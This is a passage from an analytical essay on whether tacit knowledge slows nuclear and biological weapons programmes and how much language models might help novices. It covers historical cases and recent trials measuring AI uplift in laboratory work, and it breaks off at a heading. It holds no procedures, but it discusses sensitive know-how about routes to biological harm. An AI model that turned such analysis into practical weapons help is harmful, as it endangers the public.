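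| Country | Start | First test | Years | Design help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None existed |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Detailed description, obtained by spying |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Veterans of Los Alamos and their manual |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Some Soviet data, but apparently no full design |

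France seems to have worked out its own design and took no longer than Britain. This suggests that a design is not most of what a country needs, but France also started eight years later, when far more had been published. A larger problem with the figures is that every country on the list also needed an entire industry to produce its own fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium a bomb requires. The dates are therefore a poor guide to how long the design work took by itself. MacKenzie and Spinardi make this point and decline to draw any conclusion about how many months or years a design needs.

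Livermore, a second American weapons laboratory that opened in California in 1952, could draw on the national stock of fissile material, and its cleared staff could read what Los Alamos had written. Its first two tests, in 1953, both failed. The first explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. A third test, in 1954, produced less than a tenth of the expected yield. The laboratory's first successful test was in March 1955.

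Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that the episode shows how hard the task was even for well-trained people with full access to classified information. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because Livermore had deliberately chosen not to copy Los Alamos and was trying out novel materials and techniques. Its failures therefore can't show that following Los Alamos's methods would not have worked. Other countries' first tests all seem to have succeeded, including the Soviet one, which used a close copy of a Los Alamos design. MacKenzie and Spinardi count this against any strong version of their own thesis. Livermore's failures do suggest that reading another laboratory's results did not teach its staff which changes they could safely make.

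Pakistan may be the most informative case, if the reports about it are true. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb it had successfully tested in 1966. Mastering the design reportedly took the Pakistanis several years, and one official remarked that having a cookbook doesn't mean the first cake will turn out. Dennis cites press reports that in 1982 China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs, and he thinks the design and uranium together did little to speed up the programme. If China did supply the uranium, a shortage of material cannot explain all of the delay. But the programme was secret, and nobody outside it can say how long Pakistan would have taken without the design.

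Libya tried to buy a complete system for producing nuclear weapons from A.Q. Khan, the engineer behind Pakistan's uranium enrichment, who apparently promised to supply one. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used it. He notes that Muammar Gaddafi had already bought sophisticated Western arms that his forces could not operate, and he thinks Libya would have depended on its supplier for every skill. This is plausible but untested, because Libya never seems to have received the full system and gave up its programme in 2003.

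Iraq got further with purchases. It bought specialised equipment from companies in several Western countries, searched the open literature thoroughly and obtained relevant computer programs. It still had no weapon after some fifteen years, when the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute much of this to a shortage of skilled people, since staff had to learn to use what the government had bought. But Israel had also bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, which forced the programme onto a more difficult route to fissile material. Experts disagree about how close the programme was to success.

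### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 managers at Livermore asked young physicists who knew nothing about weapons design to design a credible nuclear weapon using only public sources. They called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown country that might be next to acquire the bomb. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began that spring. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The team submitted a final design for a "hypothetical test" in April 1967, after about three person-years of work.

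The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that obtains and publishes declassified documents, has collected the surviving record of the experiment. Livermore kept the physicists apart from its weapons designers and allowed the supervising committee to communicate with them only in writing, so that no one could give away an answer through a facial expression. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), the team wrote descriptions of the tests it wanted to run, and anonymous bomb designers calculated the results and sent them back. A real country would have had to build and run those tests.

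Whether the design would have worked is uncertain. James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the report, called the experiment a success when he introduced the team's briefings, and a State Department announcement called the design workable. Dobson recalled decades later that Frank had told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. But government reviewers have removed the report's conclusions about whether it would have worked, along with nearly all the technical detail.

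In the few legible sentences of its own critique, Livermore reported that more detailed calculations, using programs unavailable to the team, disagreed with two of the team's numbers, and that confidence in the expected power of the explosion seemed unwarranted. The historian Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, found no evidence that the design was a success, though he could not show that it was a failure either. Documents released since then include officials' statements that the experiment succeeded, but not the technical assessment behind those statements. The three men probably made substantial progress towards a working design, but the record does not support citing the experiment as proof that amateurs can design a working bomb.

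The three physicists had a great deal of absorptive capacity before they began. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank thought not, because these three ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also had Livermore's computers and two decades of published research on related subjects, and unlike the scientists of 1943, they knew that a bomb was possible.

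Most importantly, the team produced only a paper design. Wellerstein points out that they had not made any fissile material, manufactured any parts or assembled anything, all of which a builder would have to do without getting killed. The experiment's report assumed that plants to produce the plutonium would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run, including the wages of several hundred people. Nautilus concludes that the limiting factor was fissile material, not scientific know-how. The cost estimates support the claim about fissile material, but because the team never tried to build the device, the experiment could not show how much practical know-how the remaining work required.

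The experiment therefore does not conflict with MacKenzie and Spinardi's thesis on manufacturing, but it partly does on design, since three newcomers got as far as they did from public documents. However, the newcomers judged their design credible without a real test, while experienced designers distrusted even the best computer models until tests had confirmed them. If the Livermore critics were right, the team was overconfident, as one might expect of people who knew the relevant facts but had no experience of being wrong about them.

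### Slower, but seldom stopped

Dennis calls missing tacit knowledge a "show slower", because a programme without it will probably fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, but will not usually come to a halt. He thinks a country is hard to stop if it has money, time and a civil nuclear industry and makes the weapon a priority, and he gives North Korea as the example. MacKenzie and Spinardi reach a similar position and compare tacit knowledge to friction in a machine.

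Iran's early work on centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, shows how such a delay can happen. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) reports that Iranian engineers had the materials and plenty of written information, yet many of their machines broke apart and at first nobody knew why. Technicians had been making a simple mistake in how they handled the parts. The engineers found it by trial and error, losing a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks of work. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation later explained the problem on television.

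Someone could have spared them all of this with a single sentence, because the missing knowledge was tacit only in the weak sense that nobody had told them. By contrast, the designer who failed to write his textbook had a judgement that he could exercise but not put into words.

States have usually obtained know-how of both kinds by sending people to learn it. Carrigan found that successful programmes almost never recruited foreigners for significant work. These programmes educated their own scientists, sent some of them to foreign laboratories, often under the label of peaceful nuclear energy, and brought them home. Five heads of South African laboratories, for example, had trained at Argonne, an American national laboratory. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its unemployed weapons scientists would leave for countries that wanted the bomb, but no such exodus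 took place. Dennis mentions a possible exception, a former Soviet weapons scientist who apparently taught Iranian specialists.

The claim that a lack of skill seldom stops a nuclear weapons programme needs some qualification. A delay gives other governments time to act, and some do. Air strikes and a lost war interrupted Iraq's programme before anyone could learn whether its engineers would have overcome their lack of skill. The cases that support Dennis also come mostly from countries that persisted until they succeeded. A government that gave up early because the work was too hard would have left much less of a record.

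The history could also overstate the difficulty. Nearly every well-documented programme aimed at a reliable arsenal and treated its first bomb as a step towards better ones. People who wanted only one crude device might avoid much of that work. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that this would be feasible for anyone who obtained fissile material. He later co-wrote a more cautious assessment, which held that a terrorist group would need people with direct experience in several separate fields. As far as anyone knows, nobody has tried to build such a device. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that nothing in their research ruled out a crude device made fairly quickly by people prepared to take short cuts. They added that South Africa had taken some short cuts, although American intelligence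 still followed its programme in reasonable detail.

### A stolen design and a downloaded model

MacKenzie and Spinardi class computer files, like written documents, as explicit knowledge. By that definition, a model's weights are explicit knowledge, as was Fuchs's description of the bomb, and a person who downloads them is in roughly the same position as Khariton's team. The comparison is useful but has several weaknesses.

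Efforts to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons have relied mainly on controlling fissile material, which is scarce and takes large, conspicuous plants to produce. Someone who uses a model to write malicious code or forge a photograph needs no comparable material. Practice is also much faster and less expensive. Livermore had its first success two and a half years after it opened, following several expensive explosions, whereas a programmer can correct a failed program and run it again within a minute, or have a model do so. Much of the know-how that delayed the nuclear programmes came from trial and error, and lacking such know-how should matter much less where trials are quick and cost almost nothing. We can therefore learn little from the nuclear record about crimes that people commit entirely on a computer. It is more relevant to physical weapons, although most of these do not depend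 on any material as tightly controlled as plutonium.

The recipients of nuclear designs were states with thousands of employees and the power to direct them. The Soviet Union needed four years to build a bomb even with a detailed description, so a few people with the same description would presumably not come close to building a comparable weapon. This is the best argument from the nuclear cases for doubting that open-weight models give small groups dangerous capabilities. Like Gilli and Gilli's argument about stealth fighters, it is weaker for smaller aims, because much of the workforce was producing fissile material or preparing for an arsenal.

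Finally, a model can answer questions, unlike a document. A Soviet engineer could not learn from Fuchs's description why a particular part had failed. The British programme may be the closer parallel, because its staff could question people who had been at Los Alamos, but they still needed five years. These advisers evidently did not remove the need for experiments, even though they had first-hand experience, which a language model lacks. However, they remembered only parts of the work, and a model is trained on a much broader range of material.

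How much a model would have shortened any of these programmes depends on what was delaying it. A model might have suggested in an afternoon why Iran's centrifuges were breaking, particularly if someone had published a description of a similar fault. It could have conveyed the judgement that Livermore's designers took ten years to acquire only if that judgement can be put into words, and most of MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence does not show whether it can.

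## Evidence from biological weapons programmes

The need for fissile material makes it hard to tell how much missing know-how delayed the nuclear programmes, but biological weapons programmes faced no comparable shortage. Most of what they needed is also used in medicine and industry, which makes it easier to buy and harder for governments to control. If materials, equipment and published science were enough, many states and terrorist groups should have succeeded, but hardly any have.

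Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argued in the article *Barriers to Bioweapons* that the main obstacle to developing biological weapons is the need for specialised knowledge, which is hard to acquire and pass on. She had interviewed scientists, technicians, managers and administrators who once worked in the American and Soviet programmes, and had searched unpublished archives, mainly in the former Soviet Union. Her 2014 book, which expands on the article, also covers Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

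### Good biologists who had to start again

Even excellent biologists needed years to learn weapons work. In the podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* (Hear This Idea), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley described Vector, a Soviet facility founded in the 1970s that recruited leading virologists from Novosibirsk. Experienced weapons scientists from another facility taught them, but they needed about five years to learn the work. The American programme hired from universities such as Harvard and MIT but had no experienced weapons scientists to teach its recruits, and its veterans told her that they took about two decades to feel they knew enough.

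She also asked former weapons scientists from both countries whether a terrorist group could do what they had done. They first said it would be easy. She then asked them to go through the stages one at a time. At each stage they thought of something else the group would have to know, or someone else it would need, and they eventually decided it wasn't so simple. Their change of mind is believable, because people who have a skill often forget that they had to learn it. Their first answer also suggests that they were not exaggerating the difficulty to make their own careers look impressive. But their interviewer already thought the work was hard, and a persistent questioner can probably make an expert less sure of almost any quick answer.

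She gives two reasons why civilian expertise was not enough. Weapons work involved techniques that ordinary laboratories had no use for. It also depended on living organisms, which react to small changes in handling and surroundings. These organisms differ so much that experience with one is of limited help with the next, and a group that fails with one agent and switches to another has to do much of its learning again. In the interview she described this as starting from scratch, but in the book she accepts that familiarity with a similar organism makes some of the learning easier.

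*Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a collection of reviews of the book with her reply, compares it with the work of her close collaborator Kathleen Vogel. Vogel's *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) criticised a "technological frame" in which analysts concentrate on the materials and technology that a group could obtain and neglect the social conditions in which people learn to use them. In 2015 the American delegation to a meeting on the treaty that bans biological weapons cited both women's research and urged other governments to take tacit knowledge into account. Vogel's criticism would apply equally to anyone who judged the danger of an open-weight model from its test scores and number of downloads.

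### How secrecy gets in the way

A biological weapons programme needs several kinds of specialist, because no one person understands all of the work. According to the book, success depends on whether these specialists can learn from each other. It helps if they work close together, move between departments and trust one another, and if somebody coordinates the stages from start to finish. Managers who punish failure make this learning harder, and in the Soviet and Iraqi programmes and in Aum Shinrikyo, penalties were severe enough that staff reported false results.

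The other influences come from outside the programme: political leaders' support and interference, the stability of its funding, its location and any foreign help. The value of foreign help depends on the recipients' absorptive capacity, so help that comes too early may go unused or even slow them down. A person who downloads an open-weight model may also not be ready to use its help, but can return to it after learning more.

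Secrecy makes most of these conditions harder to achieve. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty banning the weapons that opened for signature in 1972, and then expanded its programme in secret. To limit what any individual knew, Soviet leaders avoided direct links between parts of the programme, which caused serious trouble whenever work had to pass from the laboratory to production. The Arms Control Association's *Playing Offense and Defense on Biological Weapons* (2015), a review of the book, contrasts this with the American programme, which ended in 1969. American scientists could discuss problems with colleagues in other military laboratories, in allied countries and in universities, while KGB officers reported on the progress of Soviet facilities. One Soviet director kept political interference out of his institute and let his staff talk freely. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley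 credits people like him with much of what the programme achieved, but their successes did not spread to other facilities.

Covert groups also have to stop and restart their work. Scientists often adjust a procedure without writing the change down, so if they have to hide everything or move in a hurry, they may not be able to pick up where they left off. She therefore favours regular inspections under the treaty, even if the inspectors would never catch anyone.

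A model running on a private computer removes part of the difficulty of working in secret, because a conspirator can ask it for advice without meeting or trusting anyone. Such a model would have been less help to the Soviet programme, which had plenty of experts and kept them apart.

### Four state programmes

The book's figures for the four state programmes, with a rough estimate for the Soviet budget, are as follows:

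| Programme | Length | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years | About $35 billion | Several weapons based on long-known agents; work on genetically engineered ones stayed exploratory |
| United States | 27 years | About $700 million | A small arsenal that did not meet military requirements |
| Iraq | 20 years | Over $80 million in the last five years | Ineffective bombs |
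| South Africa | 12 years | Over $30 million | Poisons for assassination only |

Spending was a poor guide to results. The Soviet Union spent about fifty times as much as the United States. It had also started twenty years earlier, yet by the 1960s the two programmes had reached much the same point.

The programmes disappointed for different reasons. The American programme had good scientists who could talk to each other, but the armed forces gave it low priority, about a dozen agencies had a say in it, and managers kept reorganising it. Iraq began with a reasonably strong scientific base, then replaced many of its professionals with members of the ruling party. South Africa's scientists were free of political interference, but in her account the programme's director used this freedom to divert its resources for personal gain.

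This variety makes it hard to isolate the effect of tacit knowledge. The book has five cases and nearly as many explanations, and most of the failed programmes had several problems at once. Alexander Montgomery, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, had hoped for a table comparing all the cases on every factor. She replied that a table might oversimplify the complicated ways the factors interact. She may be right, but without one readers can't tell how much would have changed if, for example, Iraq had kept its professionals. Montgomery also pointed out that the Soviet programme was so dysfunctional that its failure with genetic engineering is weak evidence of what a better-run programme could do.

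### What counts as success

Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who contributed to the roundtable by Eden and colleagues, complained that the book never clearly defines success. The author referred him to a footnote where she says a working weapon must be able to cause mass casualties. By this standard, she counts three of the five programmes as failures and the American and Soviet ones as successes, even though the military was dissatisfied with the weapons.

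Hymans thought that South Africa's programme should not be counted as a failure, because its task was to equip assassins and it did so. He also suspected that indiscriminate killing might be easier than making a weapon that an army would accept. An army wants to hit a particular target with predictable effects and without harming its own troops, while a terrorist may not care about any of this. Hymans notes that the anthrax that leaked from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the city. She answered that this was an accident involving an unfinished product, and that an agent is not a weapon until someone has worked out how to deliver it. That distinction is sensible when judging a weapons programme, but less reassuring when estimating how many people could die. However, the leak came from a large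 state facility, so it does not suggest that a small group could have produced the same material.

Her definition also excludes the Rajneeshees, a religious commune in Oregon whose members deliberately gave hundreds of people food poisoning in 1984. She left them out because they used a crude method and wanted only a local effect. The failures in her book are therefore failures to make weapons of mass destruction, and they do not show that smaller attacks are equally difficult.

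Hymans still accepted the main argument. He called the idea of a lone terrorist making a genuine weapon of mass destruction in a basement "a complete Hollywood fantasy".

### Aum Shinrikyo's two programmes

Aum Shinrikyo began as a yoga school in Tokyo in the 1980s and became a doomsday cult whose leader, Shoko Asahara, wanted to hasten the end of the world. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan. It spent six years and about $10 million on biological weapons, and it also had a chemical weapons programme. The same leaders ran both programmes, which allows a comparison that the state programmes do not.

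The most detailed account is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study for the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, and his team interviewed former Aum members, several of them on death row. The prison limited each interview to an hour and banned recordings, and the head of the biological programme would not talk to them. The team acknowledges that some of what they heard may be wrong, and much of their evidence about the biological work comes from a doctor who was only intermittently involved in it.

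The cult attempted biological attacks in 1990 and 1993, and as far as anyone knows they hurt nobody. One member fell into a tank of what the cult believed to be a deadly toxin, nearly drowned, and showed no sign of poisoning. The chemical programme produced the nerve agent sarin, which the cult released in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that the two attacks killed 20 people and injured thousands. Even the chemical programme was only a partial success, because the cult built a factory to make sarin in bulk but never got it to work, and so had only what its members produced in a laboratory. The doctor believed that the cult would have mastered mass production within a few more years.

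At the launch of the study, Danzig attributed much of the difference to the kind of skill each programme required. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," he said, whereas a chemist with appropriate training could follow a recipe. The cult's leading chemist had a master's degree in chemistry. Its leading biologist had studied viruses at graduate level, but the cult's main biological projects involved bacteria. This fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's claim that expertise does not carry over well from one organism to another. The cult could also buy the materials and equipment for its chemical programme commercially.

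Danzig and colleagues also describe a badly run organisation. A small group of leaders did most of the important work themselves, which protected the secret but left other members' skills unused. Asahara's authority got projects started quickly but left decisions to people who were poorly placed to make them. The leaders often exaggerated their progress to please him. The cult also preferred to make things itself, even when getting them from outside would have been more efficient. The police did not pursue the cult energetically, but they still disrupted its work. When they arrested three leaders over a land purchase in 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police did not know about.

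Only the cult's chemical programme killed anybody. This is better explained by the chemical work leaving more room for error, and by the cult having the right person for it, than by bad management, which held back both the chemical and biological programmes. But each programme depended heavily on one or two people. With a good bacteriologist and no chemist, the difference in results might have been smaller.

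Analysts have drawn different lessons from the case. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, concluded that mass-casualty bioterrorism must be considerably harder than many people had claimed, since the cult failed despite its money, dedicated staff and strong motivation. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the CNAS research, argues that the cult's incompetence mattered as much as the difficulty of the task, and that another group might do better. He also thinks that if the cult had solved any one of its problems, the next would probably have stopped it. Danzig and colleagues warn against taking comfort when a group fails, because repeated failures and accidents did not discourage the cult's leaders, and considerable failure preceded the sarin attacks.

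Rosenau's and Danzig's conclusions are compatible, because the work was hard but the cult persisted in chemistry long enough to make progress. A language model could have pointed out some of the biologists' mistakes if they had described their work honestly. But they may not have looked very hard for mistakes while they were embellishing their reports to the guru.

Bleek knows of only one other similar non-state attempt, the anthrax letters sent to American politicians and journalists in 2001, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who would have had the practical experience that Aum's biologists lacked. Two cases are at most suggestive evidence that such experience matters.

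The record is probably incomplete as well. Nobody outside Aum noticed its 1990 attacks at the time, and the police collected samples after a later release but did not test them until the subway attack had made the cult notorious. If Aum had given up before 1994, historians might never have heard of its biological programme. Other groups may have failed without being noticed. A mass-casualty attack would be much harder to miss, so most of the missing cases are probably failures, and the true success rate is probably lower than the known cases suggest.

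### Weak, somatic and communal knowledge

Much of this history concerns "tacit knowledge", which researchers divide into three kinds. Weak tacit knowledge is judgement that an expert could put into words, or that somebody has already written down where few people would find it. Somatic tacit knowledge is physical, such as muscle memory. Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a group whose members coordinate their different skills.

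A model should help most with weak tacit knowledge and least with somatic tacit knowledge. It should help only partly with communal tacit knowledge, because it could explain one specialist's work to another but could not make them trust each other or report failures honestly.

Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published in October 2026, think that these categories leave out what matters most for judging risk. They would rather ask which skills a dangerous outcome really requires and how long those skills take to learn. Drawing on their team's laboratory experience, which adds up to about 60 years, they put the skills on a scale:

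| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in the right order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues agree that expert judgement, at the bottom of the table, is a barrier to beginners. But they object to treating tacit knowledge as a single obstacle, because the years it takes to become an expert then make basic laboratory work look harder than it is. They believe the simplest route to biological harm requires only the basic skills, and that relying on people's inexperience is therefore a weak security strategy.

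They support this by pointing out that many people have the basic skills. American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical sciences in 2022. About 7,500 students a year, some of whom are still at school, take part in iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems. Amateurs work in community laboratories, and a few teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. Training materials are widely available, and many procedures tolerate a fair number of mistakes.

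The disagreement with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is partly about the task. She studied attempts to build weapons that could cause mass casualties, from the first research to delivery, and most of the expertise that took her interviewees five or twenty years to acquire is towards the bottom of the table. If someone could do serious harm without that expertise, we would learn little from her interviews about how long that person would need. The disagreement depends mainly on whether anyone could, and we cannot determine that from the state programmes because none of them was looking for the simplest route.

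The case of Aum Shinrikyo comes closer to a test, but it can be used to support either side. Some of the cult's errors were in routine laboratory practice, which on SecureBio's scale takes weeks or months to learn. A better-organised group could have trained a member in these skills. But the cult did not correct its errors, despite having six years, millions of dollars and members with scientific degrees. People may fail to learn skills that are easy to acquire in principle if they don't realise they lack them or are too secretive to ask for help.

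### Classrooms, kits and covert groups

The student numbers also may not apply to covert groups. Students have a supervisor who sees what has gone wrong, equipment that other people maintain, and legal supplies, and they can describe a problem to anybody without arousing suspicion. A covert group has to give up most of this, and SecureBio itself estimates that supervision alone makes the difference between days and weeks for the simplest techniques. Teenagers who work at home manage with less help, but they work openly and can ask strangers for advice.

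This objection does not apply to people who formed their plans after training, or who enrolled on a course with a plan already in mind. Some states took the second route when they sent future nuclear weapons scientists abroad to study. The 131,500 graduates already have the basic manual skills, and nearly all of them are harmless. The rare exception might lack only knowledge of a neighbouring field, which a model is well suited to provide. A model may therefore give more dangerous help to a mediocre graduate than to a complete beginner.

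Techniques can also become easier for everyone. In the mid-1980s, researchers using the polymerase chain reaction (PCR) to copy stretches of DNA had to move samples between temperatures by hand and add fresh enzyme in every cycle. A heat-resistant enzyme and a programmable machine soon made both steps unnecessary, and school classes now use PCR. Manufacturers had, in effect, built much of the know-how into the product, as drone makers later did with stabilisation.

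Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considered this argument in her book and rejected the conclusion people usually draw from it. She wrote that new machines seldom automate a whole task, and that the user still has to notice when something has gone wrong and work out why. She said she would change her mind if technologies made living organisms predictable and let people switch easily from one organism to another. Lynn Eden, who introduced the roundtable, noted that the book does not discuss the gene-editing method CRISPR-Cas9, which appeared in 2012, when the book was nearly finished. Eden left open how much tacit knowledge such tools would require.

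PCR became routine because thousands of laboratories wanted to use it, and companies could make money by removing the difficult parts. No such market exists for the steps that only a weapons programme needs, so those should stay difficult for longer. Basic laboratory skills are the most likely to become easier, and SecureBio's argument depends on them. Researchers can also study these skills safely. In a 2025 trial, beginners attempted harmless laboratory tasks with and without the help of AI models.

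## Laboratory trials with beginners

Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues found no sign that access to language models helped more people complete the most demanding part of the work. Some readers took this as proof that the need for tacit knowledge protects us, while others thought the models of 2025 were not good enough yet. The trial's records partly support both views.

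### The Active Site trial

The 153 participants were novices, meaning they had little or no training in the field tested. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use language models and the internet, and 76 to a control group that could use only the internet.

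Participants first took safety training and a four-hour course in using language models. They then attempted five tasks in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff told them what to achieve, but they had to find their own methods, work out what the equipment did and pick materials from an inventory that included things they didn't need. They could try each task as often as they liked.

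The model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including two that came out during the trial. The companies' filters for dangerous biology questions were off. The internet-only group could search, watch videos and read papers and forums, but could not post questions. Network controls blocked AI tools. Four of the group's 76 members later admitted that they had occasionally used AI, but leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

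The tasks were to measure small volumes of liquid, keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus, and measure the amount of a particular RNA in a sample. The cell, DNA and virus tasks together represent the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, so Active Site chose the completion of all three as its main measure. The tasks used unrelated materials, so nobody could combine them into something dangerous.

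Active Site registered this measure publicly before the trial began, so it could not later switch to whichever result looked most interesting. The scientists assessing the samples did not know which group each sample came from. So when the team found that its pass mark for virus production was unrealistic and lowered it after the trial ended, nobody making that decision could tell which group would benefit.

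Active Site published the success rates for each task in its own summary:

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The P value for the core tasks was 0.759. This means that if models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about three times in four. It does not mean there is a 76% chance that models don't help.

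The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where the P value of 0.059 narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (80% of the model group succeeded, against 63% of the other group) and was statistically significant. That comparison is less reliable, because people who drop out of one group may differ from people who drop out of the other. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes a borderline result more likely to occur by chance. But the model group succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts, so the benefit is probably real.

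More than half of the internet-only group completed the cell culture task with no mentor and no AI. The task requires sterile technique and the ability to judge whether cells are healthy, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. The result supports Jia and colleagues' view that basic laboratory skills are easier to acquire than the phrase "tacit knowledge" suggests. The DNA and virus tasks were much harder, and fewer than one in five people in either group completed them.

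Success was also concentrated in a few people. Nine people across the two groups managed both DNA assembly and virus production. Given the rates in the table, only about four would have done so if success at one task had been unrelated to success at the other. Some participants were evidently better at laboratory work in general, as one would expect if skills in a field develop together. Multiplying the chances of success at each stage would therefore have underestimated how many people could complete all the stages.

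### What the interval rules out

The model group's success rate on the core tasks was 0.79 times that of the internet-only group, but nine successes are too few for a precise comparison. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are roughly compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate to about a quarter to models multiplying it by about 2.6. A fivefold or tenfold increase would be hard to reconcile with the results.

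Specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed before the results were known expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the model group to finish, a ratio of 2.25. That ratio lies inside the interval, so the trial did not refute it. But they overestimated the absolute difference. They expected 15 more successes per 100 people with the model, whereas an approximate calculation from the published counts puts the true difference between 10 fewer and 7 more.

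The trial was also much less sensitive than its designers intended. They chose its size on the assumption that 19% of the internet-only group would finish. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the actual rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. When successes are this rare, doubling the odds is almost the same as doubling the success rate. Because the trial would probably have missed a doubling, it can't rule one out.

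The team also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which allowed for differences in difficulty and in participants' skill. They estimated that language models make a novice 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that, under the model, the true value has a 95% probability of lying in that range. The probability of some benefit is about 86%. The team devised this analysis after the trial, so it carries less weight than the registered one, but it uses far more of the evidence and probably gives the best single estimate from the trial. It suggests that modest help is likely, and that language models are unlikely to make novices more than about 2.6 times as likely to succeed on average.

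The trial gives little reason to expect the 1.42-fold increase to compound across stages, although over five independent stages it would reach nearly six-fold. The same statistical model put the benefit for completing the core sequence at 1.32 times (0.69 to 2.35), no more than for a single task. Compounding should be weak if the same few capable people pass every stage with or without an AI model.

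The model group also tended to get further before failing. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a lead at an early step tends to carry over to later ones. Their analysis, which accounted for how far each person got, put the probability that models helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The trial was too short to show whether people who got further in eight weeks would have finished in sixteen or got stuck at the same final obstacle as everyone else.

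Participants with models sent them an average of 23 prompts a day, yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations convey some laboratory skills better than text does, which fits the idea that models help least with physical know-how. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to think them less helpful, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

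### Smaller trials

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees who had never done this kind of work each had two attempts at a three-day procedure that made harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet. The task was too easy to reveal a difference between the groups.

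On the first attempt, three people with the model and one without it completed all three days. After the second attempt, four people with the model and three without it had done so. A final laboratory test detected the protein in samples from three people with the model and two without it.

These results favour the model but provide almost no evidence that it helped. If the model had no effect, chance would still give it a first-attempt lead as large as three to one about a quarter of the time. Specialists also helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap by allowing people to succeed who would otherwise have failed. Romero-Severson and colleagues say the trial was too small for a statistical conclusion and recommend choosing tasks that hardly anyone can complete without AI.

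This advice can be taken too far. Active Site's DNA and virus tasks were so hard that few people succeeded with or without AI. A trial needs a task that the control group usually fails and the group with AI has a reasonable chance of completing. Researchers can't know in advance which tasks will meet both conditions. The easiest way to find out is to try several, which is expensive.

The Los Alamos team learned more from watching volunteers than from counting how many succeeded. In preparatory sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button that their equipment did not have. The o1 model seemed to avoid this error, but some users complained that they had to search through very long answers. The team argues that such observations should count as a main result because they show how a model helps or misleads people. It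 also wants future trials to let people attempt later stages even if they fail an earlier one, so that researchers can observe the difficulties at each stage.

Anthropic ran a similarly small laboratory trial in 2025. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, lists it as having eight participants and finding no evidence of uplift. A trial of that size could have detected only a very large effect.

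### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

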